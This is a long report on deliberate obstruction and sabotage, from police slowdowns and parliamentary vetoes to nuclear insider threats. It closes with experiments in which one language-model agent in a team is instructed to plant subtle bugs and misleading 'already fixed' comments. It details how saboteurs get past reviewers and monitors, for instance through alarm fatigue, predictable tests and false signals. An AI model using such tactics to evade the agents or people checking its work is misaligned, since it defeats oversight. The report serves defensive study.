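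San Francisco police opposed the district attorney, Chesa Boudin. Boudin complained that officers told crime victims the police could do nothing and reminded them to vote in the recall election. After voters removed Boudin, police quickly began making more stops and arrests again. A sudden recovery is stronger evidence of a deliberate slowdown than a low average is, because staffing and crime rarely change overnight. But officers may also have thought arrests had become more worthwhile because a new district attorney would be more likely to prosecute.

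A fall in police activity is also an uncertain measure of harm. Earlier studies that Wirsching cites found fewer arrests during contract disputes and after federal investigations. The drop may have left the public less safe, or officers may have stopped making unnecessary arrests. Longer waits after emergency calls are a clearer sign of worse service.

### Whether checking keeps losses small

Comparing these cases suggests that losses stay modest when an organization can divide and check the work, and grow when hidden defects reach users. The four main studies only partly support this.

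| Work | How it divides | When someone can notice poor work | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Separate contracts | During the contract, as costs and dates change | About 1% of initial contract value |
| Emergency calls | Separate calls | Immediately, though the caller can't see the cause | About 1.5 minutes on an average of 13.4 |
| Construction machines | Separate machines with many parts | Over years of use | About 5% of resale value |
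| Tires | Separate tires | Often only when one fails on the road | About 46 deaths |

Procurement fits the pattern best. One officer's poor work affects only that officer's contracts, and rising costs appear in the records while the contract is still running. The tires fit the other half of the pattern, since people drove on them for years before the defects came to light. The Caterpillar machines fit less neatly. Their defects also reached users, but the average loss was a small share of each machine's value, and the total was large because the company sold so many. Emergency calls are separate and callers notice a delay at once, but noticing does little good if nobody can tell who should fix the problem, and the relative loss was larger than in procurement.

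The measures also differ too much for an exact ranking, since minutes of waiting can't be converted into a percentage of a bulldozer's price. Krueger and Mas acknowledge a further problem with the tire study. Researchers could study those tires in such detail only because a disaster had made the company's records public, and factories where an angry workforce did no noticeable harm don't attract such attention.

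The tires also show why dividing the work isn't enough. Although the factory made each tire separately, a driver needed all four to hold. By 2000, owners had returned under warranty one in 400 of the tires Decatur made in 1995 because of tread separation. If failures were independent, about one car in 100 with four such tires would have had at least one fail this way.

Only the procurement study follows individual people. The others measure what happened when hundreds or thousands of workers had the same grievance, so their totals are of little use for estimating how much one obstructer harms an otherwise willing organization. These cases are closer to common-cause failures, because extra workers from the same factory would have shared the grievance.

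Krueger and Mas suggest that governments could require more safety inspections of goods made during a labor dispute. This remedy does not require proof of intent, which these records seldom provide, but the inspections would need to measure quality in detail. In Firestone's high-speed tests, the Decatur tires from the dispute years failed after shorter distances than tires from the other plants, yet every tire in the analysis passed the standard. An inspector would have needed to compare those distances, rather than record only passes and failures, to see that something had changed in Decatur.

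## Parliaments and councils whose rules let one member block

Unlike factory records, parliamentary records usually show who stopped the work and which rule allowed it. Most of the blocking in the four bodies discussed here was open, but a secret opponent could use the same rules to stop the work.

### The liberum veto in Poland-Lithuania

Each deputy in the Sejm, the parliament of the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth, answered to the local assembly that had sent him. Nobles regarded one another as equals and thought it unjust for a majority to overrule even one region. The liberum veto ("free veto") therefore let any deputy stop a measure by calling out "Nie pozwalam!" ("I do not allow it!").

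The rule did less harm while colleagues could persuade or frighten an objector into giving way, and while an objection blocked only one law. In 1611, for example, the Sejm dropped some measures and passed others. From the mid-17th century, however, deputies treated all of a session's laws as one package. If they had agreed on 20 laws and one deputy objected to the twenty-first, all 21 failed.

In 1652 a deputy, Władysław Siciński, vetoed an extension of the Sejm's session past its legal time limit. This set a precedent, and many people mistakenly believe that he was the first to break up a Sejm with the veto. In 1669 another deputy, Adam Olizar, ended a Sejm before it had finished its work, and in 1688 a Sejm broke up before the deputies had elected a presiding officer.

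Of about 150 Sejms between 1573 and 1763, 53 passed no laws, and the historian Jacek Jędruch attributes 32 of those failures to the veto. Failures became more common over time. Only 8 of 18 sessions passed laws under Augustus II, who died in 1733, and only one session did in the following three decades. Russia and Prussia bribed deputies to veto reforms that might have strengthened the Commonwealth. They needed to bribe only one deputy, who could then claim to be defending the nobles' liberty.

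The nobles got around the liberum veto by holding the Sejm as a confederation, a temporary association that had a stated purpose and decided by majority. Confederated Sejms introduced majority votes on most economic and tax matters in the 1760s and abolished the veto in the constitution of May 3, 1791.

Confederated Sejms decided by majority vote, which removed the protection that a lone objector had provided against a captured majority. Russian troops were in the country when the confederated Sejm of 1764 met. In 1793 Russia and Prussia coerced a majority of another confederated Sejm into approving the loss of much of the Commonwealth's territory, although a veto would probably not have stopped their armies.

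### Irish members and the closure of debate

Members of the British House of Commons had no veto, but they could delay business by talking. A group of Irish members began doing this in 1877 and kept the House sitting for 26 hours that summer. In January 1881 they set out to delay a bill that would let the government detain people in Ireland without trial. The sitting that began on January 31 lasted about 41 hours, and members debated only whether ministers could introduce the bill.

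A member could normally speak only once on each question, but every motion to adjourn was a new question. Thirty members speaking for 20 minutes each could fill ten hours, then start again on the next motion. Other business had to wait, and Hansard's *Commons Chamber*, the parliamentary record for the day the sitting began, includes a complaint that obstruction was crowding out bills for England, Scotland and Wales.

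The House already had a rule for punishing members who willfully obstructed its business, but the Speaker, who presides over debates, hesitated to use it because the speeches were in order. According to Hansard's *House of Commons* for February 2, he said that members who each kept to the rules could still be obstructing if they had combined to do so, and that he had seen evidence of this. The Irish member Justin McCarthy objected that he had spoken only twice and should not have to answer for what others did, and an honest critic of the bill could have looked like part of the combination.

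On the morning of February 2, the Speaker refused to hear more speeches and called the vote, without having to decide who was obstructing. No written rule gave him this power. The House then adopted emergency rules for urgent business. According to Hansard, members voted 415 to 63 on February 21 to put all remaining clauses of the bill to a vote at 12 o'clock.

In 1882, Prime Minister William Gladstone proposed a permanent rule for closing debates in the House of Commons. Hansard's *Fifth Night* reports that closing a debate would take more than 200 votes in favor, or more than 100 if fewer than 40 members were opposed. These thresholds were meant to stop a small group from holding up a determined majority without letting a government end a debate in a nearly empty chamber. Opponents still disliked giving a majority any power to silence the rest. Hansard's *Commons Chamber* for February 23,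 1887, describes a later version that let any member move to close a debate if the chair agreed, and the House then had to vote on the motion at once.

Under these rules, members lost the freedom to keep debating for as long as they had something to say, and the chair's judgment became decisive. Obstruction still continued. The Spectator's *The eruption being once over, the cloud of obstruction settled* describes a sitting that lasted until nearly five in the morning and got through twelve lines of a bill. The chairman had refused to allow closure on one passage, although he remarked that only two of the amendments might deserve discussion, and members quickly dropped the others.

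### The empty appeals court of the World Trade Organization

When one country accuses another of breaking the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO), a panel decides the case. The loser can appeal to the Appellate Body, which has seven seats and normally needs three members to hear an appeal. The WTO's member countries fill the seats by consensus, which means they can appoint someone only if no country present formally objects.

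The United States has blocked new appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body since 2017 (St. James, *WTO Appeals Paralysis Weakens Global Agricultural Trade Enforcement*). It did not have to remove sitting members, because their terms ran out. Two of the last three members left in December 2019, and the body could no longer hear new appeals (Kluwer Arbitration Blog, *Arbitration in the WTO*, 2020). President Trump's administration blocked the replacements, and President Biden's did not reverse this (Howse, *Unappealable but not Unappealing*).

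The United States says that the Appellate Body created rights and obligations that WTO members had never agreed to. At a meeting on November 24, 2026, it said it had identified 56 examples from 2000 to 2019, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). At the same meeting, 132 members proposed for the 102nd time to start filling the Appellate Body's seats, and the United States refused again.

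The empty seats also weaken the panels' rulings. WTO members cannot adopt a ruling while an appeal is pending, and the winner can obtain a remedy only after the appeal ends. A losing country can therefore avoid the consequences by appealing "into the void", as Pahis points out in *Appeals after the Appellate Body*. Kanth (2026) reports in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* that the United States itself appealed a ruling on its clean-energy tax credits in February 2026.

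At other steps the WTO uses the opposite default. Members adopt a panel ruling that nobody has appealed unless all of them agree to reject it, so the loser cannot stop it alone. A similar rule applies to setting up a panel. At the November meeting the United States objected to Brazil's first request for a panel on American tariffs, but it cannot block a second request by itself. Its objection to the panel therefore delays Brazil by some weeks, much less than the years that seats have stayed empty because of an objection to appointments.

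Unable to fill the seats, 19 members announced a substitute in April 2020, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA), under which arbitrators hear appeals in disputes between them. *The WTO's Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA)* (Pauwelyn, 2023) describes how it worked in its first appeal, which the arbitrators decided in December 2022. By March 2026 the arrangement had 34 participants, counting the European Union as one, according to the WTO's *Supporting the Rules-Based Multilateral Trading System* (2026).

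The substitute covers only the members that join it. The United States has not joined, so participants are no better protected than before in a dispute with the United States. Many of the 132 countries that want the Appellate Body back have not joined either.

Reform of the original system has stalled. Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026) reports that members missed their 2024 deadline for repairing dispute settlement and that talks at the March 2026 ministerial conference in Yaoundé achieved nothing meaningful. Members broadly want to keep deciding by consensus, and they would need a consensus to change the rules on disputes.

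### One senator and hundreds of promotions

The US Senate usually approves military promotions in large groups by unanimous consent. A senator can prevent this by announcing an intention to object, called a hold. The majority can still bring up each held nomination separately, but that uses more floor time. If 425 promotions each took two hours, the Senate would need 850 hours, or about 106 eight-hour days.

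For most of 2023 Tommy Tuberville, a Republican senator from Alabama, held up the promotions of senior military officers because he wanted the Pentagon to stop giving leave and travel money to service members who sought abortions. Acting officials filled hundreds of positions, according to Axios' *Senate confirms final military promotions after Tuberville's blockade* (2023). Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin complained that some officers had to do two jobs at once, according to Edwards (2023), *Over 400 Military Nominees Get Senate Confirmation*.

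Tuberville gave in when it became clear that some Republicans would help Democrats change the rules temporarily. *Tuberville Blockade Finally Concludes with Confirmation of 11 Remaining Four-Star Generals* (2023) reports that he released most of the nominees in December and that the Senate confirmed 425 within hours. The Pentagon had not changed its policy, and the Senate did not need to change its rules because a credible threat to do so was enough.

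The Senate made a lasting change in September 2025, in response to a whole party's tactics. Brookings' *Will the new Senate rule make it easier for presidents to confirm* explains that Democrats had been demanding time-consuming votes on nearly all of President Trump's nominees, and Republicans wanted to confirm 48 of them together. The presiding officer ruled that ending debate on this plan required 60 votes, and the Republican majority overturned the ruling by 53 votes to 45. They did the same for the vote on the nominees themselves.

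Considering 48 nominees one at a time would usually require 96 votes. Considering them as a group usually requires four procedural votes, regardless of the group's size, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Consideration of Nominations En Bloc* (2025). But senators in the minority lost bargaining power, because leaders no longer need all 100 senators to agree to a group. Senators also have a harder time opposing one nominee without voting against the rest.

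The new procedure excludes most federal judges and 21 of the highest executive posts. It also excludes a separate list of routine nominations, mostly military promotions, so one senator can still slow those down.

### What each response can repair

| Response | Example | What still depends on the blocker | Who gains power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority decision | Confederated Sejm | Nothing, if the blocker is outvoted | Whoever controls the majority |
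| Time limit | Closure in the Commons | The time before the limit | The chair |
| Grouping | Senate nominations | Any items outside the group | Whoever draws up the list |
| Parallel body | MPIA | Every dispute with the blocker | The countries that join |

A time limit helps against obstruction only if the work goes to a vote when time runs out. The Commons held that vote, so the majority could pass its bill. In the Sejm the session ended without one, so an opponent who could prevent an extension could block the work by waiting.

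Whether grouping helps also depends on the voting rule. If a majority can approve the whole group, one opponent can delay 48 nominees no longer than a single nominee. If approval must be unanimous, a larger group lets one opponent block more at once, as the Sejm's deputies found after they began treating a session's laws as a whole. The Congressional Research Service warns that even in the Senate, a procedural mistake in one nomination could cause the whole group to fail, although this had not happened when it wrote.

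A parallel body works best when its members can act without the blocker. Two countries in the MPIA, the substitute appeals arrangement among some WTO members, can resolve their own dispute, but no arrangement among the others can make the United States accept an appeal ruling. WTO members had to resort to a parallel body because the United States could also veto a change to the rules. In the Senate and the Commons, a majority could change the procedure, so a blocker had to worry about provoking the majority to do so.

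These four bodies are famous because the blocking was so severe, which makes them a poor guide to how often such rules cause trouble. WTO members appointed judges by consensus for about two decades before the seats began to empty. To estimate the risk, researchers would have to include the councils that decide unanimously year after year without attracting attention. It is also hard to isolate the effect of the rules in these cases. Of the 53 Sejms that passed no laws, 21 failed for reasons other than the veto, and the Commonwealth also had powerful neighbors who wanted it weak. But counts of vetoes leave out proposals that nobody made because everyone expected a veto, so the rules may have done more harm than those counts reflect.

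### Why members keep their vetoes

A veto protects a minority from being outvoted. Suppose ten towns plan to build a shared reservoir. Nine of them could later vote to take the tenth town's water, so the tenth may refuse to join unless it can veto any change to its share. The veto assures it that the others can't take its water, and all ten towns gain a reservoir they might not otherwise have built. Polish nobles valued the liberum veto for a similar reason, as a check on the king.

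Both sides of the WTO dispute can appeal to what countries consented to. In the American view, the judges added obligations that the United States had never accepted, and blocking appointments defended the principle of consent. But countries also accepted WTO rules because they expected others to be bound by them. A veto over appointments weakens that expectation, since a country that loses a case can now escape the ruling.

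Members can keep a veto over changes to their basic rights and let a majority decide appointments, maintenance and other work the organization needs to function. For example, a town that shares a water system with nine others can protect its water without a veto over pump repairs. Poland's reformers drew a similar line in the 1760s, when they introduced majority votes for most taxes and economic matters but kept unanimity for the most important questions. It is hard to agree on which matters are basic, because a member who wants to block decisions will try to classify everything as basic.

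## Studies of high-risk organizations: redundancy, slack and insiders

The crew of a nuclear reactor may have only minutes to correct a mistake, so researchers have looked closely at organizations that run dangerous technology. Much of the practical advice about redundancy and slack comes from this work. Most of their research concerns accidents, though, and advice that prevents accidents may rely on goodwill that an obstructer doesn't have.

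### Accidents that nobody intends

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies will sooner or later have serious accidents however well people run them. Their parts interact in complex ways, so small failures combine unexpectedly, and they are tightly coupled, so failures spread quickly. His main example was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a control-room light suggested that it had closed, because the light registered the signal to close rather than the valve's position. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply.

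Perrow doubted that more safety devices would prevent accidents, since every device adds a part that can fail. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, part of an emergency safety device broke off and blocked the flow of coolant. He recommended loosening the coupling between a system's parts where possible and giving up nuclear power.

A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, asked instead why some dangerous organizations have so few accidents. They observed US Navy aircraft carriers and air traffic controllers. Crews trained constantly, and several people watched the same operation. People obeyed rank in quiet periods, but when the pace rose, whoever knew most about the problem made the decisions, even if that person was junior.

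Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later turned such findings into advice for ordinary managers, such as treating small failures as warnings and deferring to expertise over rank. This literature often retells the story of a sailor who lost a tool on the deck of the carrier Carl Vinson, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. When he reported the loss, the ship diverted planes already in the air to bases on land until someone found the tool. The next day his superiors commended him at a ceremony.

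Perrow's argument still holds when some employees are hostile. If honest people can't prevent accidents in a complex, tightly coupled plant, a hostile employee makes them more likely by deliberately causing combinations of failures that would otherwise happen only by chance. Loosening the coupling therefore helps against both accidents and sabotage. The high-reliability advice depends much more on people sharing the same goals. The sailor's superiors could safely praise him for reporting a lost tool because sailors rarely make up such reports. A hostile sailor could report a lost tool every morning and keep the planes from flying.

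Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argue that the high-reliability findings have limited use for complex, high-risk systems even when nobody means harm. Air traffic control, for example, is less tightly coupled than it looks, because controllers keep planes miles apart and can hold them on the ground. The Berkeley group also chose organizations with good safety records, so its studies can't show how many organizations with bad records followed the same practices.

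### Overlap in government and Sagan's warning

In a 1969 article, Martin Landau defended duplication in government against reformers who wanted to merge offices with overlapping duties. He argued that if only one office handles a task, the task fails whenever that office fails. Engineers duplicate the vital parts of an aircraft for this reason, and Landau saw a similar principle in the US Constitution, which divides power among two legislative chambers, a president, courts and states.

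Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes another political scientist, Jonathan Bendor, who uses the example of a car with several independent braking circuits. The car loses its brakes only if all the circuits fail. Overlap can defeat an obstructer in the same way. If two offices can issue the same license, an applicant whose file stalls at one can go to the other, although an unsuitable applicant also gets a second chance.

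After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could make the sites less secure. He described three ways redundancy can backfire. The most direct is common-cause failure.

Sagan used aircraft engines to show how adding backups can make a system less safe. An extra engine can keep a plane flying when the others stop, but it can also catch fire and destroy the plane. He assumed that 40 percent of engine failures would disable all the other engines too. If each engine also fails once in 1,000 flights and a plane can fly on one engine, a million flights would lead to 1,000 crashes with one engine, about 800 with two, about 1,200 with three and about 1,600 with four. According to Sagan, Boeing used this kind of analysis when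 it gave the 777 two engines instead of three or more.

A disloyal guard is the human equivalent of the engine fire. In June 1984 the Indian prime minister, Indira Gandhi, ordered an operation against Sikh separatists who had taken over the Golden Temple in Amritsar. After she received death threats, officials posted more guards at her residence. Bunn and Sagan recount in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014) that she refused to move her Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter, because she could not claim to be secular if she removed people of one community from her house. On October 31 two of her guards killed her. Beant Singh was her long-serving favorite, and Satwant Singh had only recently joined. Sagan said in *Insider Threats* (2017), a panel discussion at the Stanford Center for International Security and Cooperation, that the two had conspired to be on duty together.

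If each guard independently has a 1 percent chance of being disloyal, a force of five has a 5 percent chance of including at least one disloyal guard, and a force of 20 has an 18 percent chance. But *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) points out that one turncoat among five guards fighting three attackers could decide the battle, while one among 20 should make little difference. A larger force helps in a gun battle because the loyal guards' strength adds up, but it would not have saved Gandhi, since a bodyguard standing beside her could kill her however many loyal guards stood at the gate.

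Supervision also matters. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated managers who keep hiring guards until a site seems secure enough. Security improves at first, but the force then outgrows the managers' ability to control it, which makes infiltration easier. Security falls before reaching their target, and they respond by hiring even more guards. The model uses no data from real sites, but a manager could check whether supervision has grown along with the staff.

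### When backups make people careless

Redundancy can also backfire through shirking, because people, unlike brake circuits, know that they have backups. In one of Sagan's illustrations, a guard working alone stops an attack 75 percent of the time, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn thought it more plausible that each addition would reduce effectiveness by 15 percent of its current level. If any one guard can stop the attack, the whole force succeeds this often:

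| Number of guards | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sagan's assumption | 75% | 84% | 83% | 76% | 56% | 0% |
| Bunn's assumption | 75% | 87% | 90% | 92% | 92% | 91% |

A small change in the assumption about shirking makes the curve level off instead of collapsing, and Bunn noted that no public data showed which curve was right. He suggested collecting data from the mock attacks that nuclear sites already stage, although guards who know they are being tested may shirk less than usual. In Ghaffarzadegan's simulation, shirking wasted effort and made the damage from infiltrators worse.

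Finally, people may use the extra safety to take bigger risks. Sagan's example is the Challenger disaster. A joint in the shuttle's booster rocket had two rubber O-rings, one as a backup for the other. The night before the launch in January 1986, engineers at the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, worried that the cold would keep the primary ring from sealing quickly enough. Four senior managers at the company dropped their support for a delay after a NASA official reminded them of the backup. But the cold had made both rings less resilient. Others attribute the decision to pressure to launch or, like the sociologist Diane Vaughan, to NASA's gradual acceptance of such risks as normal.

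Yellman (2006) objected that Sagan had overemphasized the pitfalls of redundancy. He distinguished failures that one part causes in another, as in an engine fire, from failures with a common external cause, such as the cold. The distinction is also useful for people, since separating employees from one another may contain the trouble if one hostile employee is recruiting others, but will not if a pay cut has angered the whole staff.

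### How insiders get past protection

Bunn and Sagan's guide for managers of nuclear sites collects mistakes made by intelligence agencies, armies, banks and other organizations. They chose cases where something had gone wrong, so the guide shows how protection fails but not how often it fails. Sagan told Stanford News (2017) that insider threats are ubiquitous in high-security organizations. But managers tend to think that only other organizations have disloyal staff. Guards were responsible for 41 percent of the thefts in one database of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites.

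Colleagues may see warning signs and have good reasons to ignore them. Nidal Hasan, an army psychiatrist, killed 13 people at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2009. For years he had defended suicide bombers in front of his colleagues, and he routinely failed to answer his phone when on call. Several people reported him, but removing an officer took a lot of work, and his hospital could get rid of the problem by transferring him. Amy Zegart, who studied the case, said on the Stanford panel that the army had only 83 percent of the medical officers it needed. Hasan was a murderer, not an obstructer, but an understaffed organization has the same reason to put up with an obstructer.

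Insiders also learn how the protection works. Robert Hanssen, an FBI official who spied for Moscow, searched the bureau's database for his own name to find out whether he was under investigation. At a Russian institute that Bunn visited, staff switched off the more sensitive of two radiation detectors on Thursdays because emissions from the building next door triggered it. An insider planning to steal nuclear material would have known that detection was weaker that day.

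Security tests can be just as predictable. The company that guarded the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee told its officers up to three weeks in advance which buildings a mock attack would target, and earned top scores and $2.2 million in bonuses. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences at the same plant. A new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the guards had apparently grown tired of checking them. An obstructer could cause the same fatigue on purpose by raising trivial objections until colleagues stop reading them.

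Bunn and Sagan recommend several layers of protection, because any one of them can fail. In one study, researchers found ways to defeat all 120 types of security seal they examined, in about five minutes on average. But *Lessons for Layering* (2020) warns that organizations with many layers often seriously underestimate insiders. An employee with legitimate access may already be past most of the layers.

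### The Doel 4 turbine

On August 5, 2014, someone at the Belgian nuclear reactor Doel 4 opened a valve by hand and drained the oil that lubricated the steam turbine. VRT NWS's *Enquiry into Doel 4 sabotage centres on terrorism* reports that about 65,000 liters escaped in 37 minutes. According to the Belgian broadcaster BRF, the person also turned the sign on the valve so that it still read "closed", deliberately creating the kind of false signal that a light had given operators by accident at Three Mile Island.

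The plant shut down automatically, as World Nuclear News' *Doel 4 shuts down after worker action* (2014) describes, but too late to save the turbine. The damage was limited to the non-nuclear part of the plant, and the regulator said the incident had not affected the safety of workers or the public. During the outage, Power Engineering's *Electrabel confirms Doel 4 nuclear power plant sabotage* (2014) reported that the operator, Electrabel, could lose €40 million a month. Ten years later, BRF put the total cost of the repair and the outage at almost €140 million.

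Electrabel planned to restart the repaired reactor on December 21, after four and a half months. Investigators had not found the culprit by then, but the regulator was already preparing stricter measures for every Belgian nuclear plant, according to The Brussels Times' *The AFCN imposes stricter security measures for Belgian nuclear power stations*.

The investigators never identified a culprit. Electrabel said that no outsiders had entered the plant, but too many people remained possible suspects because the access cards did not restrict individual employees closely enough and the area had too few cameras. Prosecutors considered terrorism and a frustrated employee, and closed the case in 2022. In a book published for the tenth anniversary, the energy expert Alex Polfliet points to two sabotage attempts on pumps in the preceding weeks and to two employees who had left in 2012 to join a terrorist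 group in Syria. BRF notes that this proves nothing, and nobody has claimed responsibility.

### What computer sabotage cases can reveal

CERT, a computer security center at Carnegie Mellon University, and the US Secret Service published a report in 2005 on 49 incidents of computer sabotage by insiders between 1996 and 2002. Bunn and Sagan cite a later CERT analysis of sabotage cases, in which 97 percent of the insiders had worried supervisors or coworkers with their behavior before the attack. In 92 percent of the cases, the attack followed a bad experience at work, such as a dismissal, a demotion or a dispute. Well over half of the insiders already had a reputation for being disgruntled.

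These figures describe people who had already committed sabotage, so they don't show how many disgruntled employees go on to do so. A manager who investigated everyone with the warning signs might mostly investigate harmless people. After an attack, colleagues may also remember ordinary rudeness as a warning.

The cases include only acts that someone noticed and traced to an insider. They may therefore leave out an administrator who takes three days over every request, which is harder to notice than a deleted database. Such a study would also miss the Doel saboteur. Other insiders may show no grievance. *No Dark Corners* describes a panel of experts that concluded that terrorists attacking critical infrastructure would be more likely to use an infiltrator, who has good reason to seem content, than a disgruntled employee.

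Some of CERT's advice works even if the organization doesn't know who caused the harm. The *Common Sense Guide to Prevention and Detection of Insider Threats* (2006) recommends secure backups and recovery procedures, and the third edition added an incident response plan to these recommendations. Backups let an organization recover deleted files no matter who deleted them, but they don't make up for weeks lost to an administrator who works slowly.

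### What the two-person rule stops

Under a two-person rule, nobody may carry out a critical act alone. Bunn notes that organizations handling nuclear weapons routinely enforce this rule, and that Russia's nuclear weapons guards follow a three-person rule. Such rules require slack in staffing, because a site with few guards may not have enough people to work together in this way.

Suppose one employee in 100 would tamper with a weapon if alone with it. If partners' intentions are independent, both members would be willing to tamper in only one pair in 10,000. But either partner can hold up the work by arriving late or declining to proceed, and the chance that at least one of them is hostile is about 2 percent, compared with 1 percent for a single employee. The two-person rule therefore protects against secret tampering but makes delay easier. Training a third person to stand in for either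 partner reduces the delay, but it also creates more ways for two hostile people to be paired.

The second person must also understand what the first is doing. A guard who watches an engineer type commands can't tell a repair from sabotage. The rule does little about omissions, since two people can stand next to a machine and both fail to report the crack in it.

Two people assigned to check each other may also fail together. In one database of insider crimes, about 10 percent involved conspiracies, yet in a survey of nuclear security experts, none rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat. In 2004 robbers took £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, where opening the vault required two managers. The robbers held both managers' families hostage and forced the two to help. Prosecutors later accused one manager of taking part willingly, but a court acquitted him.

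An organization can make collusion harder by pairing people at random. If a force of 20 includes two conspirators, the chance that both draw a particular two-person post is 1 in 190. With a new draw every day, they would still share that post about twice a year, but they could not arrange the date as Indira Gandhi's guards did. Random pairing does not help against coercion, because robbers can wait to see who is on duty.

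### Which safety practices an obstructer can exploit

A manager with slack can remove an obstructive approver as well as reassign the late files. But a team with plenty of slack may meet its deadlines for years without anyone asking why one member never finishes anything. A substitute also needs the passwords, files and know-how that an obstructer may have kept private, so colleagues should occasionally take over one another's work before there is a problem.

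Loose coupling, such as a stock of finished parts between two steps, gives people time to investigate a delay. It helps less against hidden defects, because the parts in the stock may be defective too.

Checks work best when they do not rely on information the obstructer controls. At Doel, a colleague who measured the oil level would have seen it falling, even though the sign on the valve indicated nothing wrong.

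Deference to expertise is easier to exploit. On an aircraft carrier, the person who knows most about a problem usually also wants the planes to land safely. A hostile specialist can call every proposal unsafe, and colleagues without the same knowledge can't contradict them. A specialist from another team could review the objections. If there is nobody else, managers can at least ask the objector to write down what would have to change for the work to go ahead, which makes it harder to keep inventing new objections.

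The right of anyone to halt work is harder to protect from abuse. Punishing false alarms would also silence honest workers, whose warnings are often most valuable when they are unsure. An organization can instead limit how long each alarm stops work. Suppose any worker may stop an assembly line, and a supervisor must then decide within ten minutes whether to restart it. A worwho stops the line three times a day for no reason halts it for up to half an hour in total. If the line could restart only with that worker's consent, it might not run at all. But a supervisor under pressure to produce may restart too soon, so where a mistake could kill someone, it is worth accepting longer stoppages and requiring a second opinion before work resumes.

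## Experiments that place a faulty agent in a team of AI agents

Most experiments on obstruction among AI agents follow the same design. Researchers build a team of language-model agents, such as a planner, a programmer and a tester, and give it tasks with known answers. They make one agent faulty, usually by instructing it to make mistakes that the other agents are unlikely to notice, and run the same tasks again. They measure the damage as the drop in the team's score.

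In this design, the agent is instructed to plant bugs, so the experiments can show how the bugs affect a team but not how often agents would plant them without being told to.

### Six teams with one faulty member

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested six existing multi-agent systems, two for each of three team structures. In a linear team, each agent passes its work to the next. In a flat team, the agents all talk to one another. In a hierarchical team, one agent directs or judges others, which also talk among themselves. The tasks were writing short programs, solving arithmetic problems with hidden traps, translating ambiguous sentences and judging which of two chatbot answers was better. The agents ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o, two older OpenAI models.

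The researchers created the faulty member in two ways. In the first, they rewrote an agent's instructions so that it still did its job but made errors that were hard to spot. In the second, they left the agent unchanged and corrupted its messages on the way to the other agents, by default changing a fifth of the lines. The second method let them control the number and type of errors exactly.

On a scale of 0 to 100, the average score fell by 5.5 points in hierarchical teams, 10.5 in flat teams and 23.7 in linear teams. Huang and colleagues think hierarchical teams did best because the agent at the top sees several answers to the same question. In one of these systems, two agents debate and a third judges, so if one debater mistranslates a sentence, the judge can compare it with the other debater's translation. In a linear team, the tester sees only the faulty programmer's program. Hierarchical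 teams may therefore do better because two agents do the same work in parallel, rather than because one agent is in charge.

The comparison also favors hierarchies in two other ways. One of the linear systems and one of the flat systems handled only programming, where losses were largest, and this may have widened the gap. In the hierarchical teams, the faulty agent was a debater or a problem solver, never the judge, though a faulty judge could have chosen the worse answer every time. Huang and colleagues did test a faulty instruction-giving agent in one linear team and one flat team. The linear team's programming score fell to 22.0 when that agent was faulty and to 26.8 when the programmer was. In the flat team, the scores were 25.3 and 29.3.

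Faulty agents lowered team scores by an average of 22.6 points in programming, 9.9 in arithmetic, 5.4 in judging answers and 4.7 in translation. One wrong comparison sign can make a program fail its tests and score nothing, while a translation with one odd word still gets most of its marks.

Teams coped better with obvious errors than with subtle ones. Code that broke the rules of the programming language did less harm than code that ran but did the wrong thing. In three systems, corrupting 60 percent of the lines in a message did less damage than corrupting 40 percent, because other agents noticed and asked for corrections. A planted error could help if the agent fixing it also repaired an older bug nearby. But all six systems accepted faulty code if a comment beside it claimed the bug was already fixed.

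Huang and colleagues also tried two remedies. They told every agent to challenge the work it received, and they added an inspector that read and corrected all messages between agents. In one linear team, a faulty programmer had cut the programming score from 76.2 to 43.3. Using both remedies raised it to 75.0 without changing the team's linear structure.

### A fixer at the end of the line

*Smarter Saboteurs, Better Fixers* (McAllister, Abdidizaji and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the linear structure itself was to blame. Its team had five agents, which worked in this order: product manager, architect, project manager, engineer and reviewer. In the basic version, no other agent acted on the reviewer's report, so the engineer's code was the final product. In the other version, if the reviewer found a fault, it passed its report to a sixth agent, the fixer, which rewrote the code. This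 added a correction stage, but the work still moved in only one direction.

The team attempted 164 short programming problems. The engineer was the saboteur, with instructions to write code with bugs that looked like honest mistakes and to add misleading comments. All the agents in a run used the same model, so the fixer was no more capable than the saboteur. The table shows the share of problems solved with models from the Qwen 3.5 family, with model sizes in billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

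| Model size | Honest engineer, no fixer | Saboteur, no fixer | Saboteur, with fixer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 23.2% | 23.2% | 23.2% |
| 4 billion | 84.1% | 81.7% | 84.8% |
| 9 billion | 91.5% | 70.7% | 92.1% |
| 27 billion | 97.6% | 43.9% | 97.0% |

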